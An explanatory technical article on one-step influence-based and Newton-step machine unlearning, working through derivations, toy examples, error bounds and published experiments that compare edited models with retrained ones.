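# One-Step Influence-Based Unlearning and How Closely It Matches Retraining

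## What removing data from a trained model is meant to achieve

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Each example shifts the weights a little, and deleting it from the database afterwards does not reverse the shift. The direct remedy is to retrain the model without the example. Influence-based unlearning is a substitute that needs less computation. It uses the slope and curvature of the training objective to estimate how far the unwanted examples moved the weights, then moves the weights back in a single step. Its value depends on how closely the result matches the model that retraining would have produced, and there are several ways to define a match.

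### Why data has to go, and why retraining is the reference

Much of the early research responded to a legal demand. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, ranks erasure among the data rights people exercise most often (*Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, 2026). *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls it an open question whether this right covers trained models, though machine learning researchers commonly assume it does. Guidance from the French regulator, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, applies the right to training sets and to models that do not count as anonymous, a category the EDPB addressed in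 a 2024 opinion. It also asks for "realistic and proportionate solutions". An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further and argues that a company need not retrain a model after one person's request and can instead leave the record out of future training runs. The existing model would then keep whatever it learned from the record, and the article concedes that no enforcement case has yet tested this position.

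Other data is removed for non-legal reasons. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the training set to change the model's behaviour, and outdated ones, such as old customer preferences. Mislabelled examples are a particularly clear case. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model trained on that photograph may well output "chair" for it, which a model trained without it almost certainly won't do. The paper measures this effect with a memorization score, which is the probability that a model trained with the example outputs its label, minus the same probability for models trained without it. The mislabelled cat scores high, while an ordinary cat photograph among thousands scores close to zero, so removing the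 ordinary one should change very little.

Researchers judge unlearning by comparison with models that were never trained on the example, and the score already contains this comparison. Retraining from scratch is known as a "gold standard" because data left out of a training run cannot affect the weights. But retraining is expensive, needs the original data, and has to be repeated as erasure requests keep arriving. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company could save up requests and retrain once per batch, but it would still retrain many times. Another exact method, SISA, splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. However, the developer has to set this up before the first training run. If a model has already been trained on all the data at once, the developer has to either retrain it or use an approximate method.

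### Loss, gradient and curvature with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its only task is to output a number close to the four measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10. The 10 is a typing error. The loss on a measurement y measures how badly the model fits it, and here it is ½(w − y)². The training loss is the sum over all four measurements, and its graph against w is shaped like a bowl. The gradient is the slope of this graph, 4w − 16. It is zero at the minimum, w = 4, which is also the average of the data. The Hessian is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes with w. Each measurement adds 1 to it, so here it equals 4 everywhere.

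Removing the 10 leaves a loss with slope 3w − 6 and curvature 3, which has its minimum at w = 2. Retraining would search for this minimum, but we can calculate it from the slope and curvature at the old weight, w = 4. The remaining loss has slope 6 there, because the slope of −6 from the erroneous measurement no longer cancels it. The slope falls by 3 for each unit that w decreases, so it reaches zero two units to the left, at w = 2. One-step unlearning does the same calculation with many weights. The result is exact here because the loss has the same curvature everywhere. For most losses the curvature varies, and the step lands near the minimum instead of on it.

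With d weights, the gradient is a list of d slopes and the Hessian is a d × d matrix. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. The loss rises quickly as the weights move from their trained values in a direction with a large eigenvalue, and slowly in a direction with a small one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as a measure of the "resistance" that the other training points offer to a removal. If the removed example had been pushing the weights in a low-curvature direction, the other points offer little resistance and the weights move far.

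A loss is strongly convex if its curvature, in every direction and at every point, stays above some fixed positive number. The slope along any line then rises steadily and crosses zero exactly once, so the loss has a single minimum. A loss that is convex but not strongly convex can be flat at the bottom, with many equally good minima. The usual fix is weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. It adds the same positive amount to the curvature in every direction, which makes any convex loss strongly convex.

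### One retrained model or many

When the training loss is strongly convex, the data alone determine the best weights, so "the retrained model" refers to a single model. Any optimizer that runs to convergence reaches it, whatever the starting point or the order of the examples. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) works with linear classifiers that have this property.

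Neural networks come with no such guarantee. The loss has many low points, training starts from random weights, and the optimizer sees the examples in small batches in random order. The random seed fixes both the starting weights and the order, so each seed leads to somewhat different final weights. Retraining with different seeds therefore produces a distribution of models, so Triantafillou and colleagues state the goal as a match between two distributions. Training also tends to stop before it reaches a minimum. Koh and Liang note that the Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downward in some directions instead of forming a bowl.

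Tests of unlearning also need to account for variation between training seeds. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, criticise the practice of running an unlearning method many times on one trained model. In their image-classification experiments, the outcome could depend on the seed used to train the original model, and repeating the unlearning did not generally make up for having only one original. Repeating a deterministic method gives the same result each time. A one-step edit is deterministic if it is computed exactly and without added noise, so a fair test of it needs several full-data models as well as several retrained ones.

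### Three senses of "close to retraining"

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) propose reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, but they do not specify how to measure the distance from that model. Three measures are in common use, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure of unlearning is the distance between the edited weights and the retrained weights. It suits convex models, where retraining leads to a single set of weights. Guo and colleagues show why a small distance does not guarantee privacy. If only one training example involves a certain feature in a linear model with weight decay, training with that example gives the feature a non-zero weight, and training without it gives a weight of exactly zero. An edit that shrinks the weight to 0.001 comes very close to retraining, but anyone who inspects the weight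 can still tell that the example was in the training set.

Closeness of outputs compares the two models' predictions rather than their weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, average the squared distance between the predictions over a set of test inputs. This makes more sense for networks than comparing weights, which can change a good deal in some directions with hardly any effect on predictions. However, the result depends on the test inputs, and it needs a baseline, since even two networks retrained with different seeds will not agree perfectly.

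The strictest sense concerns the distribution of models that the whole procedure might release. For every set S of possible models, it requires

Pr[edited model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. The number ε limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer who sees the released model learns little about which procedure produced it. Certified removal is a guarantee of this form.

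A small error in the weights does not guarantee this last condition. If retraining always gives w = 2 and the edit always gives w = 2.001, the two are always distinguishable, and the inequality fails for every ε unless δ is 1. Satisfying it with a smaller δ requires enough randomness that the weights the two procedures can produce overlap. An edited network could also satisfy the condition while its weights are far from those of any particular retrained network, just as the weights of two retrained networks are far from each other.

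### Removing influence and suppressing outputs

Under all three senses, removal can succeed even if the edited model still gets the removed examples right. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a shape classifier whose owner removes two circles and a star from the training data. Plenty of circles remain, so the retrained model still recognises the two removed ones, but stars were rare, so it misclassifies the removed star. A correctly edited model should likewise recognise both circles and misclassify the star.

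Suppression aims instead to keep certain content out of the model's outputs. A developer can train the model to refuse, or put a filter between the model and the user. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removal nor suppression achieves the other's aim. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce that number, because it has seen many others and can assemble digits. A filter that blocks the number doesn't change the number's influence on the weights. Yoon and colleagues collect evidence that suppressed material often comes back when someone rephrases the question, fine-tunes the model briefly, or stores its weights at lower precision.

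Confusing the two aims distorts the scores. A common test of forgetting measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one and treats less overlap as better, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even though a retrained model would often give partly correct answers. Yoon and colleagues also describe a developer who must remove mathematical reasoning traces that the model should never have trained on. A model that blocks the questions in that dataset could still have any general skill the traces taught it. By the retraining standard, it can keep that skill only if a model trained without the traces would also have it.

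Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling it "untraining" to reverse the effect of specific examples and "unlearning" to remove the whole concept or behaviour those examples represent. By these definitions, one-step influence edits do untraining. If the goal is a model that cannot give dangerous advice, even an edit that perfectly matches retraining might fail, since the remaining data may teach the model the same thing.

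### One step against many

The best-known alternatives change the weights over many small training steps. Gradient ascent reverses training on the examples to be removed, raising their loss a little at each step, and negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler related method. Yoon and colleagues class both as suppression of output likelihood. In the example of the four measurements, gradient ascent on the erroneous 10 pushes w down from 4, past the retrained value of 2, and on towards minus infinity, because the loss on the 10 doesn't show where to stop. The one-step edit uses the curvature to set the size of a single change to the weights, although computing that change may itself take many iterations.

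Yu and colleagues prove a stronger result against repeated gradient ascent. They take linear regression with more weights than examples and train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, so the models differ slightly. Each ascent step multiplies this difference by factors greater than one in the directions that the forget examples span. Their predictions diverge exponentially, and eventually at most one of the models can be close to the retrained one. Language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters behaved similarly. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, gradient ascent cut the average log-probability of the targeted responses by 7.9 when the forget set was the first of four training stages, but by only 0.18 when it was the last.

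The theorem covers methods that use only gradients on the forget set. It doesn't cover the one-step edit, which uses a Hessian that contains information about the retained data. The theorem's conclusion may still hold for the edit, because the edit also starts from weights that depend on the order of training.

### Where the method comes from

The calculation behind one-step unlearning is much older than the problem of removing data from trained models. Statisticians had long used the jackknife, which estimates the variance of a result by leaving out each observation in turn and recomputing. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, instead lowered an observation's weight very slightly and took the derivative, which for a one-parameter estimate is the observation's own term divided by a summed slope. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation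 in Linear Regression*, computed how far a least-squares fit moves when one point is removed, without refitting. In employment data for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest standardised error, but deleting 1951 moved the fit most. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, developed such diagnostics for logistic regression, and Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, trace the single Newton step for data removal to that paper. Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982) is the textbook treatment. In 2017 Koh and Liang brought the formula to modern machine learning, mainly to explain predictions and find errors in datasets. In 2020 Guo and colleagues turned a Newton step into certified removal, a deletion method with a guarantee.

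### Notation

The forget set contains the examples to be removed, and the retain set contains all the others. The full-data model is trained on both sets, and the retrained model is trained only on the retain set.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training examples |
| w | full-data weights |
| w_R | retrained weights |
| g_F | gradient of the loss at w, summed over the forget set |
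| g_R | gradient of the loss at w, summed over the retain set; equal to −g_F at an exact minimum |
| H | Hessian at w of the loss on all the data |
| H_R | Hessian at w of the loss on the retain set |
| λ | weight decay: each example's loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² |
| γ | damping, a positive number added to the diagonal of a curvature matrix before inversion |

Losses are sums over examples unless otherwise noted. Koh and Liang average instead, which makes their Hessian n times smaller and puts a factor of 1/n in front of their formula, but the resulting step is the same. Damping values do need rescaling, because a γ chosen for an averaged loss corresponds to nγ for a summed one.

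## Deriving the one-step edit

### The influence step

Deleting a forget set changes the training loss abruptly, and calculus deals more easily with gradual changes. The influence step therefore starts from a loss in which the forget set still counts, but counts for less. Let L be the training loss on all the data, L_F the part of it that comes from the forget set, and t a number between 0 and 1. Let w(t) be the weights that minimise

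L − t·L_F.

At t = 0 this is the full-data loss, so w(0) = w. At t = 1 the forget set has no weight left, so w(1) = w_R. As t grows, w(t) moves along a path from the full-data model to the retrained one. The slope is zero at a minimum, so everywhere on this path

∇L(w(t)) − t·∇L_F(w(t)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to t. The first term changes because the weights move, which contributes the Hessian times their velocity w′(t). The second term changes because the weights move and also because t itself grows. At t = 0 this leaves

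H·w′(0) − g_F = 0, and so w′(0) = H⁻¹g_F.

This is the initial velocity of the weights. If it stayed constant until t = 1, the weights would reach w + H⁻¹g_F, which is the influence step.

For the measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10, the whole path is w(t) = (16 − 10t)/(4 − t), which goes from 4 to 2. With g_F = −6 and H = 4, the influence step gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. It falls short of 2 because the weight speeds up along the path. Its velocity is −1.5 at the start and about −2.67 at the end, since the curvature drops from 4 to 3 as the 10 is gradually removed.

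The formula adds the gradient, whereas training subtracts it, because training moves the weights downhill on the loss and removal has to move them back uphill on the forget set's part of it. The 10 had pulled w upwards, so its gradient is negative and adding it pushes w back down. In Koh and Liang's derivation, raising an example's weight by ε moves the model by −ε times the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Removing an example from their averaged loss means setting ε = −1/n, so the two minus signs cancel and the result is again a plus. Signs vary between papers. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, point out that statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to an example, which flips the sign.

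### The Newton step

The Newton step skips the path and works directly with the retain-set loss L_R. For a change s in the weights, the best quadratic approximation to that loss around w is

L_R(w) + g_R·s + ½ sᵀH_R s.

Its slope is g_R + H_R s, which is zero at s = −H_R⁻¹g_R. Moving there gives the edit w − H_R⁻¹g_R. At an exact minimum g_R = −g_F, so the edit becomes w + H_R⁻¹g_F. It then differs from the influence step only in using H_R instead of H, which still includes the curvature of the examples being removed. For the four measurements, this is the earlier calculation, 4 − 6/3 = 2, which gives the retrained value exactly.

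The Newton step is exact for every least-squares problem in which H_R is invertible, however large the forget set or extreme its examples. An example with features x and target y has the loss ½(xᵀw − y)², whose second derivative is the matrix xxᵀ. This matrix doesn't depend on w or y, so the curvature is the same everywhere and the quadratic approximation equals the retain-set loss. Weight decay is also quadratic, so the step remains exact when it is added. Izzo, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models*, therefore treat the Newton step for linear regression as another way to retrain. Guo and colleagues point out that because the edit leaves no error, certified removal doesn't need random noise to mask it.

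The influence step is inexact even here because its Hessian, H, still includes the curvature of the removed examples. In a convex model that curvature can't be negative, so g_FᵀH⁻¹g_F is never larger than g_FᵀH_R⁻¹g_F. The influence step therefore never goes further than the Newton step in the direction of g_F.

### What happens to the weight decay

If each example's loss carries its own weight-decay penalty, removing m examples also removes m penalties. The forget-set gradient is then

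g_F = (sum of the m data-loss gradients) + mλw,

and the retain-set Hessian has λ(n − m) added to its diagonal instead of λn. Guo and colleagues use this convention. It corresponds to averaging the loss over the examples and keeping λ the same when the dataset shrinks. Izzo and colleagues and Koh and colleagues instead add one penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the whole sum and leave it alone when data goes. The mλw term then disappears, and H_R keeps the full λ on its diagonal.

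The choice between a per-example penalty and a single fixed one changes the answer because it changes the retrained model. If each of the four measurements has a penalty with λ = 1, the full fit drops from 4 to 2, and the retrained fit is 1. At w = 2, the gradient for the measurement 10 is −8 from the data plus 2 from its penalty, or −6. The retain-set Hessian is 6, so the Newton step gives 2 − 6/6 = 1. A single fixed penalty of strength 4 produces the same full fit of 2, but retraining gives 6/7, about 0.86, and so does the Newton step, 2 − 8/7. Using the per-example Hessian but omitting the penalty from the gradient gives 2 − 8/6, about 0.67, which matches neither retrained fit.

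### Cost and additivity

Suppose a linear model has d weights. Each example contributes a d × d matrix to the Hessian, so forming it takes about nd² operations, and inverting it takes about d³ more. The influence step needs this inverse once. After that, each request costs one matrix-vector product. The Newton step needs a different H_R for each forget set, and so a different inverse. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) gives these orders of magnitude for a request to remove m examples:

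| | Influence step | Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| Before any request | nd² + d³ | nd² |
| At each request | d² + md | d³ + md² + md |

With 1,000 weights and 100,000 examples, forming the Hessian takes around 10¹¹ operations and inverting it takes around 10⁹. An influence step for one example then takes about 10⁶, a thousandth of the operations a Newton step needs. The gap matters most when requests arrive one at a time, which is why Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022) choose the influence step in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal*. Their method handles m separate requests in on the order of md² operations, while a new inversion for each request would take md³.

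In linear regression, removing k examples changes the Hessian by a matrix of rank k, so the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula can turn the old inverse into the new one in about kd² operations. Izzo and colleagues use this to get the exact answer with roughly k times the computation of an influence step, so there is little reason to approximate when removing only a few examples. The shortcut requires a fixed penalty, because dropping a per-example penalty changes every diagonal entry of the Hessian, and that change does not have low rank.

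The influence step for a group is also the sum of the steps for its members, because H⁻¹ is the same for every example. For the 3 and the 10, the gradients at w = 4 are 1 and −6, so the influence steps are +0.25 and −1.5, and removing both examples gives 4 − 1.25 = 2.75. Newton steps don't add up this way. Removing both examples leaves a curvature of 2, so the Newton step goes to 4 − 5/2 = 1.5, the correct mean of 1 and 2. Adding the separate Newton steps, +1/3 and −2, gives about 2.33 instead. Two Newton steps taken in turn do reach 1.5, but only if the second uses a gradient and Hessian recomputed after the first.

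Additivity lets a developer compute each example's step in advance and combine the steps as requests come in. It also makes it feasible to search for the small group of examples whose removal would change a result the most, which is the problem studied in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024). Additive scores can be ranked and the top examples taken, whereas group Newton steps would need a separate calculation for each possible group. The paper therefore adds up the single-example Newton steps, the calculation that gave 2.33. Rubinstein and Hopkins study the same sum under the name rescaled influence functions. They also propose multiplying it by n/(n − m) to account for the curvature lost when the whole group is removed.

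### What the derivations assume

Both derivations need a loss that can be differentiated twice. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. Its second derivative does not reflect how close an example is to the corner, and Koh and Liang found that influence estimates for such a model were far too large. When they computed the estimates from a smoothed version of the loss, the predicted changes correlated at 0.95 with those after retraining. For penalties with corners, Suriyakumar and Wilson follow the influence step with a correction, called a proximal step, that applies the penalty directly.

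The Hessian also has to be invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, the formula divides by zero curvature there. Weight decay prevents this in convex models, and developers usually add damping for neural networks. H_R can lack an inverse even when H has one. If only the forget set contains a certain feature and there is no weight decay, the retained data don't determine that feature's weight, so many retrained models are equally good. The influence formula still returns an answer, but there is no single set of retrained weights to compare it with.

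Outside least squares, the one-step edit is accurate only if the curvature barely changes along the step. After a Newton step, the remaining gradient on the retain set is the average change in H_R along the step, multiplied by the step. In logistic regression, an example to which the model gives probability p contributes p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the Hessian. An edit that moves p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts this contribution from 0.25xxᵀ to 0.09xxᵀ, so a step based on the old value can miss the retrained solution. Edits that barely change the retained predictions are much less likely to have this problem.

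The influence step also requires that the forget set supply only a small part of the total curvature. The 10 supplied a quarter of it, so the step covered only three quarters of the distance to the retrained value.

### If training had not converged

Replacing −g_R by g_F is legitimate only at an exact minimum. If training stopped early, a total gradient g = g_F + g_R is left over, and the Newton step splits into two parts:

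−H_R⁻¹g_R = H_R⁻¹g_F − H_R⁻¹g.

The g_F term removes the forget set, and the g term is a Newton step that continues the unfinished training. The influence step, H⁻¹g_F, leaves out the g term.

Suppose training on the four measurements stopped at w = 5. The retain-set slope there is 9, so the Newton step goes to 5 − 9/3 = 2, exactly the retrained value. Of these 3 units, 5/3 come from removing the 10 and 4/3 from finishing the training. The influence step goes to 5 − 5/4 = 3.75 and leaves the training unfinished. The Newton step is clearly better if the retrained model would be trained to convergence, but if retraining would also stop early, the extra training may move the edited model past the one it is supposed to match. Any gain in test accuracy after a Newton edit may also come from the extra training rather than the removal.

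Koh and Liang derived this split for a single reweighted example and noted that the training part is roughly the same for every example. It therefore doesn't affect a ranking of examples by influence, which was their purpose, but it matters to someone who wants to release the edited weights.

Papers also disagree about which formula to call the influence method. Izzo and colleagues write it as w − H⁻¹g_R, where g_R is the retain-set gradient and H is the full Hessian, and a review by Zhang, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) prints the same version beside the Newton step. At an exact minimum, this equals w + H⁻¹g_F. Away from a minimum, it also continues the training, so starting from w = 5 it gives 5 − 9/4 = 2.75, while w + H⁻¹g_F gives 3.75.

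### Leaving out the curvature

An edit that needs less computation replaces the inverse Hessian with a single positive number τ and moves the weights to w + τg_F. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) derives it from a linear approximation of the loss. A linear function has a direction of steepest descent but no minimum, so the derivation gives the direction of the step but not its length, which the developer has to set by tuning τ against some measure of successful forgetting.

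With one weight, a well-chosen τ can still give the exact answer. For example, τ = 1/3 moves the four-number fit to 2. With many weights, a single τ usually can't match the Newton step in every direction. If the retain-set curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the gradient is 1 in both, the Newton step moves the weights by 0.01 and 1. The gradient-only step moves them equally far in both directions, so it overshoots in the first or falls short in the second. Its advantage is that it needs only the gradients of the affected examples and doesn't use the rest of the data.

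### Correcting features and labels

Sometimes an example is mostly fine and only part of it has to go. Warnecke and colleagues mention a celebrity's home address that appears in thousands of social media posts. Deleting all the posts would throw away a lot of harmless text. They therefore replace the affected examples with corrected versions, extending a formula that Koh and Liang had used to study changes to a training input. If g_new is the summed gradient of the corrected versions at the old weights, the edit is

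w + H⁻¹(g_F − g_new).

If there are no corrected versions, g_new is zero and the edit is the ordinary influence step. A correction doesn't change the number of examples, so any per-example penalties cancel.

Suppose the 10 should have been a 1. Its gradient at w = 4 changes from −6 to 3, and the edit gives 4 − 9/4 = 1.75, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 1. The influence step is exact this time because correcting a target in least squares doesn't change the Hessian. The Hessian of logistic regression at given weights doesn't depend on the labels either, so the influence and Newton steps are the same for label corrections, though neither is exact. Changing a feature does change the Hessian. To remove a feature, Warnecke and colleagues set it to zero in every example, compute the edit, and delete the corresponding input from the model.

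They tested the method on three kinds of model. In a linear classifier for Android malware with about 2,000 features, they removed 100 features at a time. Retraining took 6.82 seconds on average, the curvature-based edit 0.63 and the gradient-only edit 0.02. The reported speed-ups, 4-fold and 90-fold, are smaller than these times imply. Inverting the Hessian accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the work in the curvature-based edit.

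The next model was a small text generator with 3.3 million weights, trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with an invented telephone number inserted many times. Before the edit, the number was the model's most likely completion of the sentence containing it. Warnecke and colleagues replaced the digits with ordinary phrases, and both edits reduced the number's exposure, a measure of how likely the model is to produce it compared with other numbers of the same length, to almost zero. Retraining did too, but one more pass of ordinary training on the corrected text often left the number extractable. However, they used exposure to tune τ and reported the best of three replacement phrases, so the result shows how well the edits can work when tuned. It also covers only one output, and doesn't establish that the weights or other predictions match those of a retrained model.

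The hardest test was an image classifier with 1.8 million weights and deliberately swapped labels in its training data. Warnecke and colleagues corrected the labels in batches of 512 and edited only the final layers. The curvature-based edit took about 21 seconds, while retraining took more than 15 minutes. With 2,500 swapped labels, the edited model was nearly as accurate as one trained on clean data. With 10,000, neither edit repaired the damage sufficiently.

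## How large the error is for convex models

A Newton step gives exactly the retrained weights when the loss is quadratic. Logistic regression has a convex but not quadratic loss, and a model with one weight can show the resulting error. This model has no features and gives every example the same probability of being positive, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With five positive and five negative training examples, the loss is lowest at w = 0, where p = 0.5. Removing three negatives leaves five positives among seven examples, so retraining gives p = 5/7 and w ≈ 0.916.

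At w = 0, each negative example has a gradient of 0.5, and every example has a curvature of 0.25. The three removed examples therefore give g_F = 1.5, while H is 2.5 and H_R is 1.75. The influence step goes to 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the Newton step goes to 1.5/1.75 ≈ 0.857. The Newton step misses the retrained weight by 0.059 because the curvature changes between w = 0 and that weight. The influence step misses it by 0.316, mostly because its Hessian still includes the three removed examples.

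### The gradient residual

Let s be the Newton step. Moving from w to w + s changes the retain-set gradient by the curvature along the way, multiplied by s:

gradient at w + s = g_R + ∫₀¹ H_R(w + ts) s dt.

Here H_R(w + ts) is the retain-set Hessian a fraction t of the way along the step. By construction, s solves g_R + H_R(w) s = 0, and subtracting this leaves

gradient at w + s = ∫₀¹ [H_R(w + ts) − H_R(w)] s dt.

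The gradient remaining after the step can be nonzero only if the curvature changes along the step. If the Hessian changes by at most K per unit of distance, the remaining gradient has length at most (K/2)‖s‖², where s is the step, so the bound for a step half as long is a quarter as large.

Guo and colleagues call this remaining gradient the gradient residual and use its length to measure the error of an edit. For a strictly convex loss, the residual is zero only at the retrained model. Computing it takes one pass over the retained data and no retraining. In the ten-example model, the Newton edit gives each of the seven remaining examples a 0.702 probability of being positive. The expected number of positives is then 4.914 and the actual number is 5, so the residual is −0.086.

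The residual is a gradient, so converting it to a distance requires the curvature. The gradient changes from the residual at the edited weights to zero at the retrained weights. If the curvature along the line between them is at least μ, the distance is at most the length of the residual divided by μ. In the example, the smallest curvature along this line is 7 × 5/7 × 2/7 ≈ 1.43, so the distance is at most 0.060. The true distance is 0.059.

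When a model has many weights, residuals of equal length can correspond to very different distances from the retrained weights. A residual of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of 0.00001 in a direction with curvature 1,000, and to 0.1 in a direction with curvature 0.1. Per-example weight decay guarantees a curvature of at least λ(n − k) after k removals, so dividing the residual's length by that number always gives a valid bound on the distance, though often a loose one. Multiplying the residual by the inverse Hessian at the edited weights gives a much better estimate, and moving the weights by that amount is a second Newton step. In the example, a second step moves the weight to 0.9156 and reduces the error to less than 0.001.

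### Bounding the residual

Certified removal masks the residual with random noise. The developer has to choose the amount of noise at training time, so a bound that holds for any example is useful. Guo and colleagues derive such a bound for linear classifiers, assuming that every feature vector has length at most 1, each example's data-loss gradient has length at most C, and the second derivative of the loss changes by at most κ per unit change in the model's score xᵀw.

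At the full-data minimum, the weight-decay term nλw balances the sum of n data-loss gradients, so λ‖w‖ is at most C. The removed example's gradient, including its own penalty, is then at most 2C long. The curvature of the retained loss is at least λ(n − 1), which limits the Newton step to 2C/(λ(n − 1)). The retain-set Hessian changes by at most κ(n − 1) per unit of distance. Multiplying this rate by the square of the longest possible step gives

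residual ≤ 4κC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression they take κ = 1/4 and C = 1, so the bound becomes 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With λ = 0.001 and n − 1 = 10,000, it equals 100. That bound is useless, because the retain-set gradient is at most 2 before any edit, so leaving the model alone has a better guarantee. With λ = 0.01 and n − 1 = 60,000, the bound is about 0.17. Dividing that by λ(n − 1) = 600 shows that the edited weights are within 0.0003 of the retrained ones.

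A second bound uses the step that the developer has actually computed:

residual ≤ κ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖.

X is the matrix of retained feature vectors, ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and Xs lists the changes in the retained examples' scores. The worst-case bound assumes that the removed example shifted the weights in the direction with the least possible curvature. The data-dependent bound is small whenever the step is short and the retained predictions barely change.

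Guo and colleagues compared the two bounds on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude larger than the data-dependent one, which was far above the true residual. A large bound is therefore weak evidence that an edit is inaccurate. The length of the step varied greatly between examples. The ten images with the longest steps showed oddly shaped digits, while the ten with the shortest looked typical, which suggests that outliers are the hardest examples to remove.

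Removing examples in one batch gives a weaker guarantee than removing them one at a time. The worst-case error bound grows with k² for a batch of k examples but only with k for k separate edits, because each separate edit uses a freshly computed Hessian. Removing 100 examples at once multiplies the single-example bound by roughly 10,000, compared with 100 for removing them one at a time.

### Leverage and the influence step

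In linear regression the Newton step is exact, so the influence step's only error comes from the removed examples' curvature in H. An example's leverage is

h = xᵀH⁻¹x,

a number between 0 and 1. If the example's target rises by one unit and the model is refitted, its fitted value rises by h. Removing the example subtracts xxᵀ from the Hessian. Its gradient is a multiple of x, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

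(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹g_F = H⁻¹g_F/(1 − h).

The left side is the true change in the weights, and H⁻¹g_F is the influence step. Each of the earlier measurements 1, 2, 3 and 10 has leverage 1/4, so dividing the influence step of −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2, the correct change. Removing an example with leverage 0.9 moves the weights ten times as far as the influence step does. The formula again assumes a fixed penalty or none.

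Without weight decay, the leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of weights d, so the average over n examples is d/n. A model with 100 weights and a million examples has an average leverage of 0.0001, and the influence step is nearly exact for a typical example. With 3,000 weights and 4,000 examples, the average is 0.75, and a typical step covers only a quarter of the distance to the retrained weights. Weight decay lowers the leverages, so the step falls less short.

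In logistic regression, the corresponding leverage is h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the model's predicted probability for the example. Dividing the influence step by 1 − h gives the Newton step for removing that example. This step still has some error because the curvature changes as the parameters move.

### Removing groups of examples

Koh and colleagues tested how well the influence estimate performs when whole groups of training examples are removed. They trained logistic regressions with weight decay on five datasets, with tasks that included spam detection and predicting hospital readmission. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training examples, then retrained without each group. They chose most groups so that the examples shared a feature value, formed a cluster or had a strong influence on the same test example. Removing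 such a group should change the model a lot, which is the hardest case for an estimate designed for small changes.

The estimated and actual effects on predictions and losses ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. But the estimates were generally too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. The Newton step was much more accurate on the four datasets where it was computed, with its largest errors on the hospital data.

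Edited models can be inaccurate even when the rank correlation is high. If every influence step covered exactly half the distance to the retrained weights, the groups could be ranked perfectly even though every edited model was badly wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the correlation does not hold, and did not explain why it was so consistently high on real datasets.

Leverage offers an explanation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each example's influence step by its own 1 − h and add up the results:

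w + Σ H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 − hᵢ),

where the sum runs over the forget set. For logistic regression this is the sum of single-example Newton steps described earlier, and it still needs only one matrix inverse. If all the removed examples have similar leverage, the plain influence estimate is too small by about the same factor for every group. The estimates then come out too low but in the right order, as Koh and colleagues had observed.

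If this explanation is right, influence estimates should stop ranking groups reliably when leverage differs between the groups, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found such a case. They trained logistic regressions on features from fixed, pretrained networks or on word counts, and removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples. On 9,600 images of cats and dogs with 2,048 features each, the estimates fell short by such different amounts, depending on how the groups were chosen, that a larger estimate no longer reliably meant a larger effect. The rescaled estimates stayed close to the results of retraining.

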